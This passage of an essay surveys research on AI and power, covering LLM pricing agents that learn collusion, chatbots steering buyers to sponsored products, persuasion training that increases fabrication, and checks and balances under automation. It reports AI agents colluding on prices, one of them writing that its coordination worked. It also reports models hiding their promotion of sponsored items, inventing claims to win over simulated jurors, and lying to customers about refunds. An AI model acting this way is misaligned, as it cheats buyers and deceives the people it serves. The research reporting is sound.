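To see what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price and watched the other. When both had been charging 1.78 for a good that cost 1 to make, the other program lowered its price to about 1.54 in the next round. In most cases prices then climbed back within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first program's total profit by 3 to 4 per cent, counting later profits slightly less than earlier ones. Across all the sessions, such cuts were unprofitable more than 95 per cent of the time. Programs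 with no memory of past prices, which could not respond to a cut this way, charged close to competitive prices. This is good evidence that prices stayed high because the programs had learned to punish price cuts, and not simply because they had failed to find the best price.

The main weakness of the experiment is how long the programs took to settle down. In a typical setting, they needed an average of 850,000 rounds, which would take a shop that changed its prices once a day more than 2,300 years. They began to raise their prices much earlier, though.

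Language models remove this obstacle because they are already trained. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers over 300 rounds. Each copy was given the prices from the last 100 rounds, along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also an AI.

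The models quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, and how far above depended on a few words in their instructions. One version mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more, while another just repeated that profit was the goal. The second version led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A manager could easily write either version without thinking of collusion.

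The models often wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced a model's notes with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war. The model then charged substantially more. In a version of the paper from August 2026, they report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a far more capable model.

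### Whether this happens outside the laboratory

These markets are much simpler than real ones. They usually contain two sellers who run the same software with the same goal, whereas real competitors differ and there are often more of them. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) added such differences one at a time. Most of the sellers in the study used a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. A "patient" seller was one instructed to maximise profit over a long period.

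| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| The same, but one model is much smaller | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One language model and one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

The objection is therefore partly right. A market with five sellers, or with two that use different kinds of software, may be fairly safe. But a difference in the models' abilities did not help buyers, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Some markets, such as an air route or the petrol stations in a small town, have only two or three sellers, and competitors may well buy their pricing software from the same supplier.

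How a seller sets up its pricing software also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied identical goods, where every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Most ordinary pricing algorithms, tested against one another, ended up charging close to cost. Language models kept prices high when they chose a new price every round and saw the full history of both sellers' prices. When they received only summaries of their own profits and revised their plans every 25 rounds, they moved towards competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues conclude that a regulator who inspects only the model and its instructions could miss what drives prices up.

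There is less data from real markets. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. This is what we would expect if the algorithms were responding to each other. If they were simply better at setting prices, a station should have gained from using one even when its competitors did not.

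Fish and colleagues cite research by Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that companies that adopted AI pricing later raised their markups, the gap between price and cost, faster than others. This is weaker evidence of harm, because markups also grow when costs fall, and companies that adopt AI early may be better run in other ways. Still, the finding and the spread of the tools both suggest that the question is becoming practical. The share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI for pricing.

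Courts have an easier task when companies share information, because someone has to decide to share it and a prosecutor can look for that decision. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted the sharing of data between competitors. When programs learn to punish price cuts, there is no such decision to find, and as Calvano and colleagues point out, competition policy usually targets explicit agreements. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, nonetheless warned companies in a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues that they remain responsible for their software.

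AI agents that can send messages may also collude openly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Written proposals like this would at least leave evidence for investigators. Keppo and colleagues found that their agents responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion, so companies can also reduce the risk.

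### Assistants that recommend what pays their owner

People increasingly ask AI what to buy. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30 to 45 per cent of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23 per cent made a purchase with its help in December 2025. Chatbots are expensive to run, and by spring 2026 major companies were experimenting with sponsored content in them.

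Salvi and colleagues tested how much an AI assistant could influence people's choices if its owner told it to favour certain products. They asked 2,012 people who often read e-books to choose one from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly picked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

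Of the people who used the search engine, which placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent chose a sponsored book. The share was slightly higher, at 26.8 per cent, with a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. It rose to 61.2 per cent when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books. The share was 40.7 per cent with a chatbot told to hide what it was doing.

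Warnings and labels hardly helped. In another group, the researchers told people in advance that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored", and 55.5 per cent still chose a sponsored book. The difference from the unlabelled version was too small to rule out chance. A rule that only requires assistants to label advertisements might therefore protect buyers very little if the assistant can also argue for the product. A rule that kept payment from influencing what the assistant writes would address the larger effect, since position alone changed few people's choices.

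This effect is much larger than in the trial of hidden political persuasion, where the chatbot had difficulty bringing up its subject. A shopping assistant doesn't have this problem because the customer has asked for a recommendation. The customer may also have no firm preference among the products on offer.

It is less clear that the steering harmed anyone. After choosing a book, people could keep it or swap it for one dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no clear difference between the groups. People therefore seem to have valued the books they were talked into about as much as others valued theirs. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, but most people who had chosen to keep their book still did.

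But the experiment left out the reasons to expect harm. The books were free to the participants, and because the researchers chose the sponsored ones at random, they were on average as good as the rest. In a real market, the sellers who earn most on each sale can pay most for a recommendation. A seller who makes 5 on each sale can offer the assistant's owner up to 5 for a sale it would otherwise have lost, while a rival who charges less and makes only 1 can offer at most 1. An assistant that recommends whatever earns its owner the most would therefore tend to recommend overpriced goods. Sellers may also raise prices to cover what they pay for recommendations. On the other hand, people would probably check more carefully before buying a car than before picking a free book.

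The results show what assistants could do, but not that any company has given its assistant such instructions. A company could go further and train a model to sell, and outsiders may find that training harder to discover than a written instruction.

### Whether competition returns the gains to buyers

The economist Daron Acemoglu's *Harms of AI* (2021) fits practices like these into a wider argument that, although AI can improve products, companies and governments are developing and using it in ways that strengthen them against workers and citizens. A shorter version for VoxEU describes two ways data can cost consumers money. A company that knows its customers better can charge each of them closer to the most they would pay. Collecting data can also weaken price competition where there are only a few sellers. This could happen if, for instance, each company tailored its product so closely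 to its existing customers that they no longer saw a rival's product as a good substitute.

A buyer may not benefit from keeping her own data private, because a company can often guess what she would pay from the behaviour of people like her. Acemoglu concludes that promoting competition may not be enough, and that governments may also need to regulate how companies use AI and redirect research towards more useful kinds of AI. But he wrote in 2021 that there was no conclusive evidence that these harms were imminent or large.

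People usually reply that competition will pass most of the gains from AI on to buyers. The example of the three buyers supports this reply. Suppose a second company can also make the good for 2 and knows what each buyer would pay. If the first company charges 10, 7 and 4, the second can win all three customers by charging slightly less, and the first can then undercut it in turn. Prices fall towards 2, and the buyers together keep nearly 15 instead of nothing, even though both companies know everything about them. The experiments also support the reply, because prices came close to the competitive level with five sellers and with most ordinary pricing algorithms.

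Comparison tools should strengthen this effect by making it easier to find the cheaper seller. Salvi and colleagues note that a chatbot could help people work out what they want, find products that suit them and spot misleading claims. But comparing prices is less useful if sellers charge different customers different prices. Public prices can also help sellers monitor one another. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices were lower when one seller had less data on its rival's past prices, because it could not reliably detect and punish price cuts. The evidence is mixed, though, as Bichler and colleagues found that ordinary algorithms reached competitive prices sooner when they could use their rivals' prices.

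If buyers rely on AI assistants to make the comparison, they need to know whether the assistant is working for them. Agents that bargain on a buyer's behalf might help, if no seller pays them. Competition between assistants could drive out the dishonest ones only if customers noticed the dishonesty and left. In the experiment with e-books, when the chatbot openly pushed people towards sponsored books, 22 per cent said they had noticed any bias. When it had instructions to be subtle, fewer than 15 per cent did.

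## Does a better pursuit of votes or profit serve people worse?

When AI helps a party win votes, people end up better or worse off depending on whether it helps the party more with improving their lives or with changing their beliefs. A simple, made-up model shows why.

Suppose a party has 100 units of effort. It spends x on real benefits, such as better schools, and y on persuasion, and wins √x + b√y votes. The square roots mean that each extra unit achieves less than the one before, and b measures how well persuasion works. The party does best when one more unit of effort would win equally many votes on either side:

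1 ÷ (2√x) = b ÷ (2√y), which gives y = b²x

With b = 1, the party splits its effort equally between persuasion and benefits. If AI raises b to 2, the party spends four times as much effort on persuasion as on benefits, and it wins more votes while giving people less.

| What changes | Effort on benefits | Effort on persuasion | Votes | Benefits people get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.1 |
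| Persuasion works twice as well | 20 | 80 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| The same effort produces twice the benefits | 80 | 20 | 22.4 | 17.9 |
| Both of these | 50 | 50 | 28.3 | 14.1 |
| Voters give benefits twice the weight | 80 | 20 | 22.4 | 8.9 |

People end up worse off only if AI improves persuasion much more than everything else. If persuasion becomes twice as effective, a 30 per cent improvement in producing benefits is enough to prevent this.

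The bad result also depends on extra persuasion always winning extra votes. If persuasion could win at most 7.1, because the remaining voters had made up their minds, a party with better AI would reach that limit with 12.5 units of effort and spend the other 87.5 on benefits, which would rise to 9.4. If persuasion worked only by telling voters about real benefits, so that votes were b × √x × √y, the party would split its effort equally between persuasion and benefits however large b became.

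Competition alone doesn't help. If two identical parties both get the better AI, each moves to 20 and 80, neither gains a seat, and voters get 4.5 whoever wins. The same arithmetic applies to companies that divide their budgets between improving a product and selling it. But the doubling of b is an assumption. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of hidden persuasion hardly moved opinion.

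*The Division of Understanding* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about voters in a fuller model of an election. Voters who understand more respond more strongly to better policy, which gives candidates more reason to offer it. The paper notes that the effect on welfare can differ when elections must also select good politicians.

### What models learn when only success counts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether AI models become less honest when researchers train them to win. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The researchers told the models to be compelling but stay faithful to the source.

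For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions of a text. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 customers, voters or followers, who explained what they thought of each version and picked one. El and Zou then trained the first model on the version that the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Finally, GPT-4o checked the texts for deception.

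The paper's abstract reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The table's results all come from the second method, which was more successful on average. The first column of figures shows how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's, so 50 per cent would mean no improvement.

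| Task and model | Contests won after training | Deceptive texts before | Deceptive texts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. But most of the increases were small. GPT-4o flagged between 1.8 and 2.5 per cent of the same untrained Llama pitches on repeated checks, so the rise to 2.6 per cent may be noise. Llama's posts, however, became more popular while containing fewer false figures.

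The test for deception was also crude. For elections and social media, it checked only whether a text contained numbers that were not in the source. It therefore counted true figures from the model's training data as disinformation, and missed every lie that contained no number.

The experiment used a simulated audience, which is a poor substitute for a real one. Many of its members were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, misleading sales pitches still increased, by 18 per cent on average, but false figures in campaign statements did not increase.

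The gains in sales carried over to real people. In 925 choices between pitches, 38 participants preferred the trained Llama's version 56.2 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers did. But the participants never received the products, so they could not find out that a pitch had misled them and shop elsewhere next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know more than simulated ones and punish fabrication.

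In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in a setting where made-up claims are easier to catch. Their models acted as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and could use only a fixed list of evidence. The models' reward depended almost entirely on how much they changed the belief of a juror, played by another AI model.

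With a juror who initially put the chance of guilt at 10 per cent, training increased the smaller model's effect on that estimate from 49 percentage points to 86. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more claims when they tried to sell houses or give nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

Honest tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in belief. The models could have learned to rely on these, but the reward did not favour honest tactics over dishonest ones. Instructions forbidding certain tactics helped at first, but their effect faded as training continued.

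Subtracting points for every deceptive or coercive tactic worked better. The models then used less than half as many of these tactics, but the smaller model's persuasiveness rose by only 27 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent without the penalty. Results improved further when the models first studied honest arguments by a stronger model. A company can therefore make its sales model more honest, but it will lose some sales. If its rivals don't do the same, it will lose customers to them unless buyers or courts punish the lies.

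A motive to deceive doesn't always lead to deception. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test of 18 models as customer-service agents. Each model first had to correctly identify what a customer was owed, such as a refund. It then got a business reason to refuse, but no instruction to lie. On average the models lied in about a quarter of cases, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in just over half. Further training that favoured the company did not clearly make lying more common. How a developer trains a model seems to matter at least as much as the commercial pressure on it.

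### Why rulers might want a divided public

Cheap persuasion could also change what those in power want the public to believe. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling group that can pay to shift public opinion. The group wants one of two policies now but may want the other later. Whichever policy has majority support goes through, and if the public is evenly split, the group chooses. Large shifts in opinion cost disproportionately more than small ones.

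Suppose that shifting opinion by 10 percentage points costs the group 1, shifting it by 20 points costs 4, and getting the policy it wants is worth 10. It currently wants a policy that 70 per cent of people support. If it leaves opinion as it is, it has an even chance of wanting the opposite policy next year and having to shift opinion by 20 points, so its expected cost is half of 4, or 2.

The group can do better by turning people against its own policy. If it lowers support to 60 per cent now, it pays 1 today and has an even chance of paying another 1 next year, for an expected total of 1.5. The policy still passes this year, and switching policy later costs less.

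Kunievsky proves that a single ruling group never moves public opinion away from an even split, and that it moves opinion towards one faster when persuasion is cheaper. If nearly everyone agrees and persuasion is expensive, the group may leave opinion alone. But once the public is evenly split, the group keeps it that way, because majority rule then no longer restrains the group, which can get either policy without spending anything on persuasion.

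If two groups with opposite aims take turns in power, an evenly split public becomes dangerous for the group in office, because its successor can reverse the policy for free. In the example, the successor would pay up to 10, enough to shift opinion by about 32 points. The group in office may therefore try to raise support for its policy to 82 per cent, at which point its rival would no longer pay to reverse it. So competition can produce broad agreement instead of division.

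Cheaper persuasion makes such majorities harder to defend. If the cost of shifting opinion halved, the group would need about 95 per cent support, and if the cost fell much further, no majority would be safe. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long rivalry, both groups then go back to keeping the public evenly split.

The model doesn't show whether people are worse off. The ruling group could be selfish, or it could be seeking support for policies that are best for everyone. Kunievsky also leaves out the harm from division itself, such as political violence. "Polarised" here means only that opinion is evenly split, which can happen without hostility. The model also assumes that rulers can reliably shift public opinion as they want, but experiments so far suggest that this is still difficult unless people willingly engage in a conversation.

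### Who chooses what AI optimises

In *The means of prediction and the production function of AI* (2025), the economist Maximilian Kasy argues that most controversial uses of AI are controversial because people disagree about the goal, and that the main question is who gets to choose it. He rejects the view, often expressed, that the harms of AI are mistakes in optimisation. On that view, a social media feed promotes clickbait because it maximises clicks today instead of users' long-term interest, and a better measure would fix it.

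Suppose an employer uses AI to reject job applicants who might join a union. A more accurate system would reject more of them, serving the employer better and the applicants worse, and no improvement in the optimisation would change that. Similarly, the party in the effort-splitting model makes no mistake when it spends 80 units on persuasion, because this wins it the votes it wants.

Kasy argues that whoever controls the "means of prediction", which are data, computing power, expertise and energy, sets the goals. Kasy cites an estimate by researchers at Google DeepMind that a model's errors fall ever more slowly as its size and the amount of training data grow. By that estimate, doubling a model's size removes only about a fifth of the error caused by its limited size. Building a leading model therefore costs billions of dollars, which is why few organisations control these resources. The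 argument is weaker for persuasion, where a small model that anyone can download was nearly as persuasive as the leading ones after extra training.

Kasy doesn't think giving people control over their own data would solve the problem. Suppose a health insurer wants to learn which customers are likely to develop a disease. It can truthfully promise that nobody will be able to identify the people who contribute their records, so each person has little reason to refuse. But once the insurer has learned the pattern, it can turn away everyone who fits it, including people who never shared anything. Kasy concludes that the people an AI system affects should share in deciding what it optimises.

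If Kasy is right, better AI helps people where their interests match the organisation's and hurts them where the two conflict, so the same company can serve its customers better and its job applicants worse. This changes what the second premise means, because there would be no particular level of skill at which the pursuit of votes or profit becomes harmful.

The experiments partly support Kasy. Wei and colleagues could make their models considerably more honest by changing the reward, so the owner decides how honest a model should be. But some of the harm came from error. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising when they had made something up, and even an owner who chose the goal with everyone's interests in mind would have to fix that.

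### Whether facts and rivals protect people

Persuasion can also leave people better informed, as when a chatbot changes a voter's mind by showing her good evidence. But in the 2025 experiments, the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. If one side does mislead people, its rivals have a reason to say so.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested both ideas in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Sometimes a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. At other times, two AI advisers argued for opposite answers.

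The single adviser was persuasive whether or not it was right. When people started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, 75 per cent ended up correct. When people started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49 per cent stayed correct. These effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. With two opposing advisers, accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent.

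Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found the same pattern using a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, on little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser made no clear difference. Weaker AI models that judged the debates mostly gained little, which matters if people rely on such models to check claims.

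This is good evidence that opposition helps, but the experiments tested it under ideal conditions. Both sides used the same model, had equal space, and addressed someone who read both. Voters may hear only one side, or one side far more often. Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared AI with elite debaters, warn that campaigns with the most capable AI could beat rivals who have a stronger case. The claims in the debates were also either true or false, while many political disagreements are about what people value.

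Even after the debate, two of every five answers about the scientific developments were wrong. A rival will also expose only what it gains from exposing. Two companies whose algorithms keep prices high both profit from staying quiet about it, and two parties may both prefer that voters never ask who pays for their campaigns.

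## What do checks and balances depend on, and does AI remove it?

Rivals usually expose each other only when they gain by it. The designers of the US constitution faced the same problem inside government, and tried to arrange its offices so that each officeholder would gain by resisting the others. James Madison explained the idea in *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay published in February 1788 to urge New York to accept the constitution. Economists have since built formal models of it. Some researchers now argue that, more basically, checks and balances also depend on governments and companies needing people to do their work, and that AI could change this.

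### Ambition against ambition

Madison thought written limits on each branch of government would not be enough. Each branch also needed the means to resist the others, and its members needed a personal motive to do so. He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." For example, a senator who enjoys her power will object when a president takes over the Senate's work, even if she doesn't care much about the constitution.

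This works only if the branches don't depend on one another. Madison wanted each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the others' members and setting their pay, because a judge whose salary the legislature controls is independent in name only. Politicians do appoint judges, but Madison expected judges to stop feeling indebted to them once they held office permanently. He also relied on American society having so many interests, classes and religious groups that a majority would seldom unite to oppress everyone else.

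AI could weaken that safeguard without any change to the constitution. If most income went to the owners of a few AI companies, fewer groups would have the money to resist them.

Madison called these arrangements "auxiliary precautions". The primary control on a government, in his view, was its dependence on the people.

### Two bodies that have to agree

Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, modelled politicians who would abuse their power if they could. Elections limit the abuse but don't end it. In a simplified example, taxes can raise 100, and staying in office is worth 60 to a ruler who decides everything alone. If voters throw out anyone who takes anything, the ruler does best to take all 100 and lose the next election. Voters lose less if they re-elect a ruler who takes no more than 40, because taking 40 and staying in office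 is worth as much to the ruler as taking 100 and leaving.

Suppose a president decides how much tax to raise, and a legislature decides how to spend it. If the president raises more than public services need, the legislature can keep the surplus. The president would gain nothing and might lose the next election, so he or she keeps taxes low. The legislature could still try to divert money meant for services, but if the budget needs the president's approval, a president who wants to be re-elected will refuse.

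This check works only if the two bodies have conflicting interests and neither can act without the other. If the president and the legislature agreed to share the surplus, voters would in effect face a single ruler again. If each could spend without the other's consent, voters might be even worse off, because each could take whatever the other left in the treasury. AI would therefore weaken this check if it helped one body act alone.

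Some indirect evidence supports models of this kind. In *The Size and Scope of Government*, Persson and Tabellini compared countries around 1990 and found that government was smaller under presidential systems than under parliamentary ones, as they had predicted. But a small government can still be corrupt, so this doesn't directly show that separating powers reduces what politicians take.

### Why voters sometimes remove the checks

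Voters sometimes choose to weaken checks and balances, even though these limit what politicians can take. In December 1999, 72 per cent of those who voted in Venezuela approved a constitution that abolished one house of the legislature and gave President Hugo Chávez more power. Voters in Ecuador in 2008 and Bolivia in 2009 also strengthened their presidents. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) argues that this choice can be reasonable, because checks that limit what a president can take also make the president cheaper for the rich to buy.

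In their model, a poor majority elects a president who wants money but also cares about the poor. Suppose again that taxes raise 100:

1. Without checks, the president takes 30 and gives the poor 70. Beyond 30, the president would rather see the money go to the poor. This also makes bribery unprofitable, because the rich would have to pay more than 10 to get the payments to the poor cut by 10.
2. With checks, the legislature stops the president from taking anything, and the poor get all 100. But a president with no other gains will accept a fairly small bribe. If the rich manage to offer one, and the president cares enough about money, the poor get nothing.
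3. If q is the chance that the rich can organise a bribe, the poor can expect 100 × (1 − q) with checks and 70 without. They are better off without checks if q is above 30 per cent.

Honest courts can change the result. If q is 50 per cent, the poor vote to remove the checks. But if the courts prevent half of all bribes, the chance of a successful bribe falls to 25 per cent, and the poor are better off keeping the checks. In the model, bribery also represents lobbying and other influence outside elections.

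If the model is right, checks are less secure where a few people own most of the capital, because a few large owners can probably organise more easily than thousands of small ones, which would raise q. In one version of the model, greater inequality also makes voters more likely to remove the checks, because they have more to lose if the rich block redistribution. Higher tax revenue can have the same effect. If taxes raised 200 and the president still took 30, the poor would remove the checks once q passed 15 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues apply this result to resource-rich countries, and it might also apply to a country with large AI profits that are easy to tax.

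So if AI moved income from workers to a few owners, voters might give a leader sweeping powers to fight those owners, concentrating political power with the majority's consent. The majority would gain from this only while the leader kept caring about its interests, which the model simply assumes.

The evidence fits the model fairly well but doesn't prove it. Rafael Correa, who as president proposed Ecuador's new constitution, told supporters, "We won the elections, but not power", and said banks, the media and the old parties still held it. In a 2008 survey of 18 Latin American countries, poorer people were more likely to support a president closing congress in countries where the elite seemed to control politics than in stronger democracies. But, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge, the presidents never explicitly argued that checks make leaders cheaper to buy.

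Forteza and Pereyra (2017) offer another explanation, in which voters loosen the checks on leaders who say the country needs radical reform. Some Latin American presidents who won support for weaker checks favoured freer markets, which is hard to explain if voters mainly wanted redistribution.

### Power that comes from being needed

Even with legal authority, a president needs others to collect taxes, process paperwork and, in the worst case, fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence may have protected people more than elections have.

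States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, invested in education under autocratic governments and became democracies after about two generations. Tax systems work because most people pay without constant coercion. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police and army, and those people might refuse orders or let someone else overthrow it if it treats their communities too badly.

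AI could reduce each kind of dependence. A government could tax AI profits instead of wages, use surveillance and autonomous weapons in place of many police officers and soldiers, and have AI apply rules that officials now apply with some discretion. These steps might seem like improvements, bringing less crime, less petty corruption and faster services. Citizens would still vote, but a government would lose less by ignoring them.

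AI could make it less likely that anyone refuses an illegal order by reducing the number of people needed to carry it out. Suppose an order needs 100 people, and each refuses with a probability of 5 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent. If AI could do the work of 95 of them, that chance would rise to 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the last two rows of this table show:

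| People needed | Chance that each refuses | What stops the order | Chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | One refusal | 0.6% |
| 5 | 5% | One refusal | 77% |
| 100 | 1% | One refusal | 37% |
| 100 | 5% | More than ten refusals | 99% |

A leader who can choose loyal helpers, or do without the few who refuse, may not need AI to get an order carried out. Refusals are also unlikely to be independent, because people watch what their colleagues do. In the extreme case where everyone refuses together or nobody does, the order succeeds 95 per cent of the time whether it needs 100 people or 5. AI therefore removes the most protection when an order needs many people who decide independently and whom the leader can't easily replace.

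AI systems could refuse illegal orders too, if their developers trained them to. But a thousand copies of one system would probably all refuse or all obey, so they would not protect people as well as a thousand officials with different consciences.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) similarly argues that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government builds schools partly because educated citizens earn more and pay more tax. Silicon Valley companies offered free meals and laundry because their engineers could otherwise leave for a competitor. If AI could do the same work better and more cheaply, investing in people would no longer be profitable.

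Drago and Laine expect companies to replace their staff from the bottom up. A company first hires fewer junior employees, because its experienced staff can do more with AI. It then stops hiring juniors, and a recession or a bad quarter gives it a reason to lay off those it still has. As AI improves, it lays off managers too, and eventually a few companies may run with no human employees. A company that keeps its staff out of kindness risks losing to competitors that replace theirs.

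Customers' preference for human workers may not protect jobs such as teaching, although people often argue that it will. Most parents would prefer a human teacher, but Drago and Laine argue that a government with no use for educated workers has little reason to pay for schools.

This answer overlooks that parents in a democracy can vote out a government that closes schools. Retired people don't work or serve in armies, yet democratic governments spend heavily on their pensions. But pensions also have support from people the state still needs, who have parents of their own and expect to grow old. Nobody knows how well voting would protect people if the state needed hardly anyone's work. The danger is greatest if AI also makes it easier to put down revolts or to win votes without serving voters.

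### What happened in countries that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their income without relying on most citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, because they depend on payments for a natural resource, usually oil. Countries with abundant resources tend to have slower growth, more poverty and worse government than countries with varied economies. This pattern is called the resource curse, and Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after it.

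A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that those with relatively strong democracies did not. This is some evidence that governments become less answerable when they need their citizens' taxes less. Bad government may also have kept other industries from growing, and so left some countries dependent on oil.

Oil doesn't always leave people poor. Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each country had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, where public services grew quickly, the death rate of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where a small group around the president kept the money, it fell only from 263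 to 109.

Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by the threat of revolt: rulers share the money when they need to prevent one. Omanis seem to have benefited because they posed a serious threat, even though the state could manage without their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect most plots early and might use cheap autonomous drones against an uprising. Rulers who share wealth because they fear a revolt can also stop once they no longer fear one.

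Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. Its state oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and the country has remained a democracy. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil. By then it also had capable officials, little corruption, working courts and a press that scrutinised the government. People could use these checks to decide who controlled the oil money.

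This is encouraging for countries that already have strong institutions, but Norway's have never been tested by a state that doesn't need its people at all. Oil provides about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue, compared with about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Norway still needs taxes from other sources, and people to staff its offices, hospitals and army. Even Saudi Arabia needs human soldiers and police. Oil revenue can replace taxes but can't do the work of soldiers or officials, so a state that used AI for that work could depend on its people much less than any oil state has.

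Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If AI companies and their corporate customers provided as large a share as oil does in rentier states, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun. Norway's experience suggests that this would be a warning but would not by itself mean democracy was failing.

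Drago and Laine describe research by MacInnes and colleagues on how weapons affected the distribution of power in the ancient world. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated. When iron became available, rulers could arm much more of the population, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. Whether AI concentrates power may similarly depend on how many people can afford AI good enough to matter.

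### Speed and secrecy

Even a court or regulator with full legal powers can fail if it acts too late. Someone has to notice a problem, gather evidence, reach a decision and enforce it. If a case took two years and the company changed its AI system every month, the judge would rule on a system 24 versions out of date. The FTC's inquiry into personalised pricing gave the companies 45 days just to explain what they do.

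Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to develop faster than regulators can adapt. They also point out that employers who hire people face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, while few such rules or costs apply to AI. This gives companies another reason to replace workers before the law catches up. A government with good enough surveillance could also predict protests and prevent them before they start.

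Everyone who helps with an abuse can also report it. An organisation that needs only a few helpers can therefore keep an abuse secret much more easily, just as it is less likely to face a refusal.

A legislature can also summon an official and ask why she refused someone a licence. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI decisions may be too complex for people to review, or that people may need more AI to review them. But software can record every instruction it receives and every step it takes, which few officials do. In some cases AI could make government easier to inspect, if courts, legislators or journalists have a right to see the records and the government can't alter them.

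### Will organisations stop needing people?

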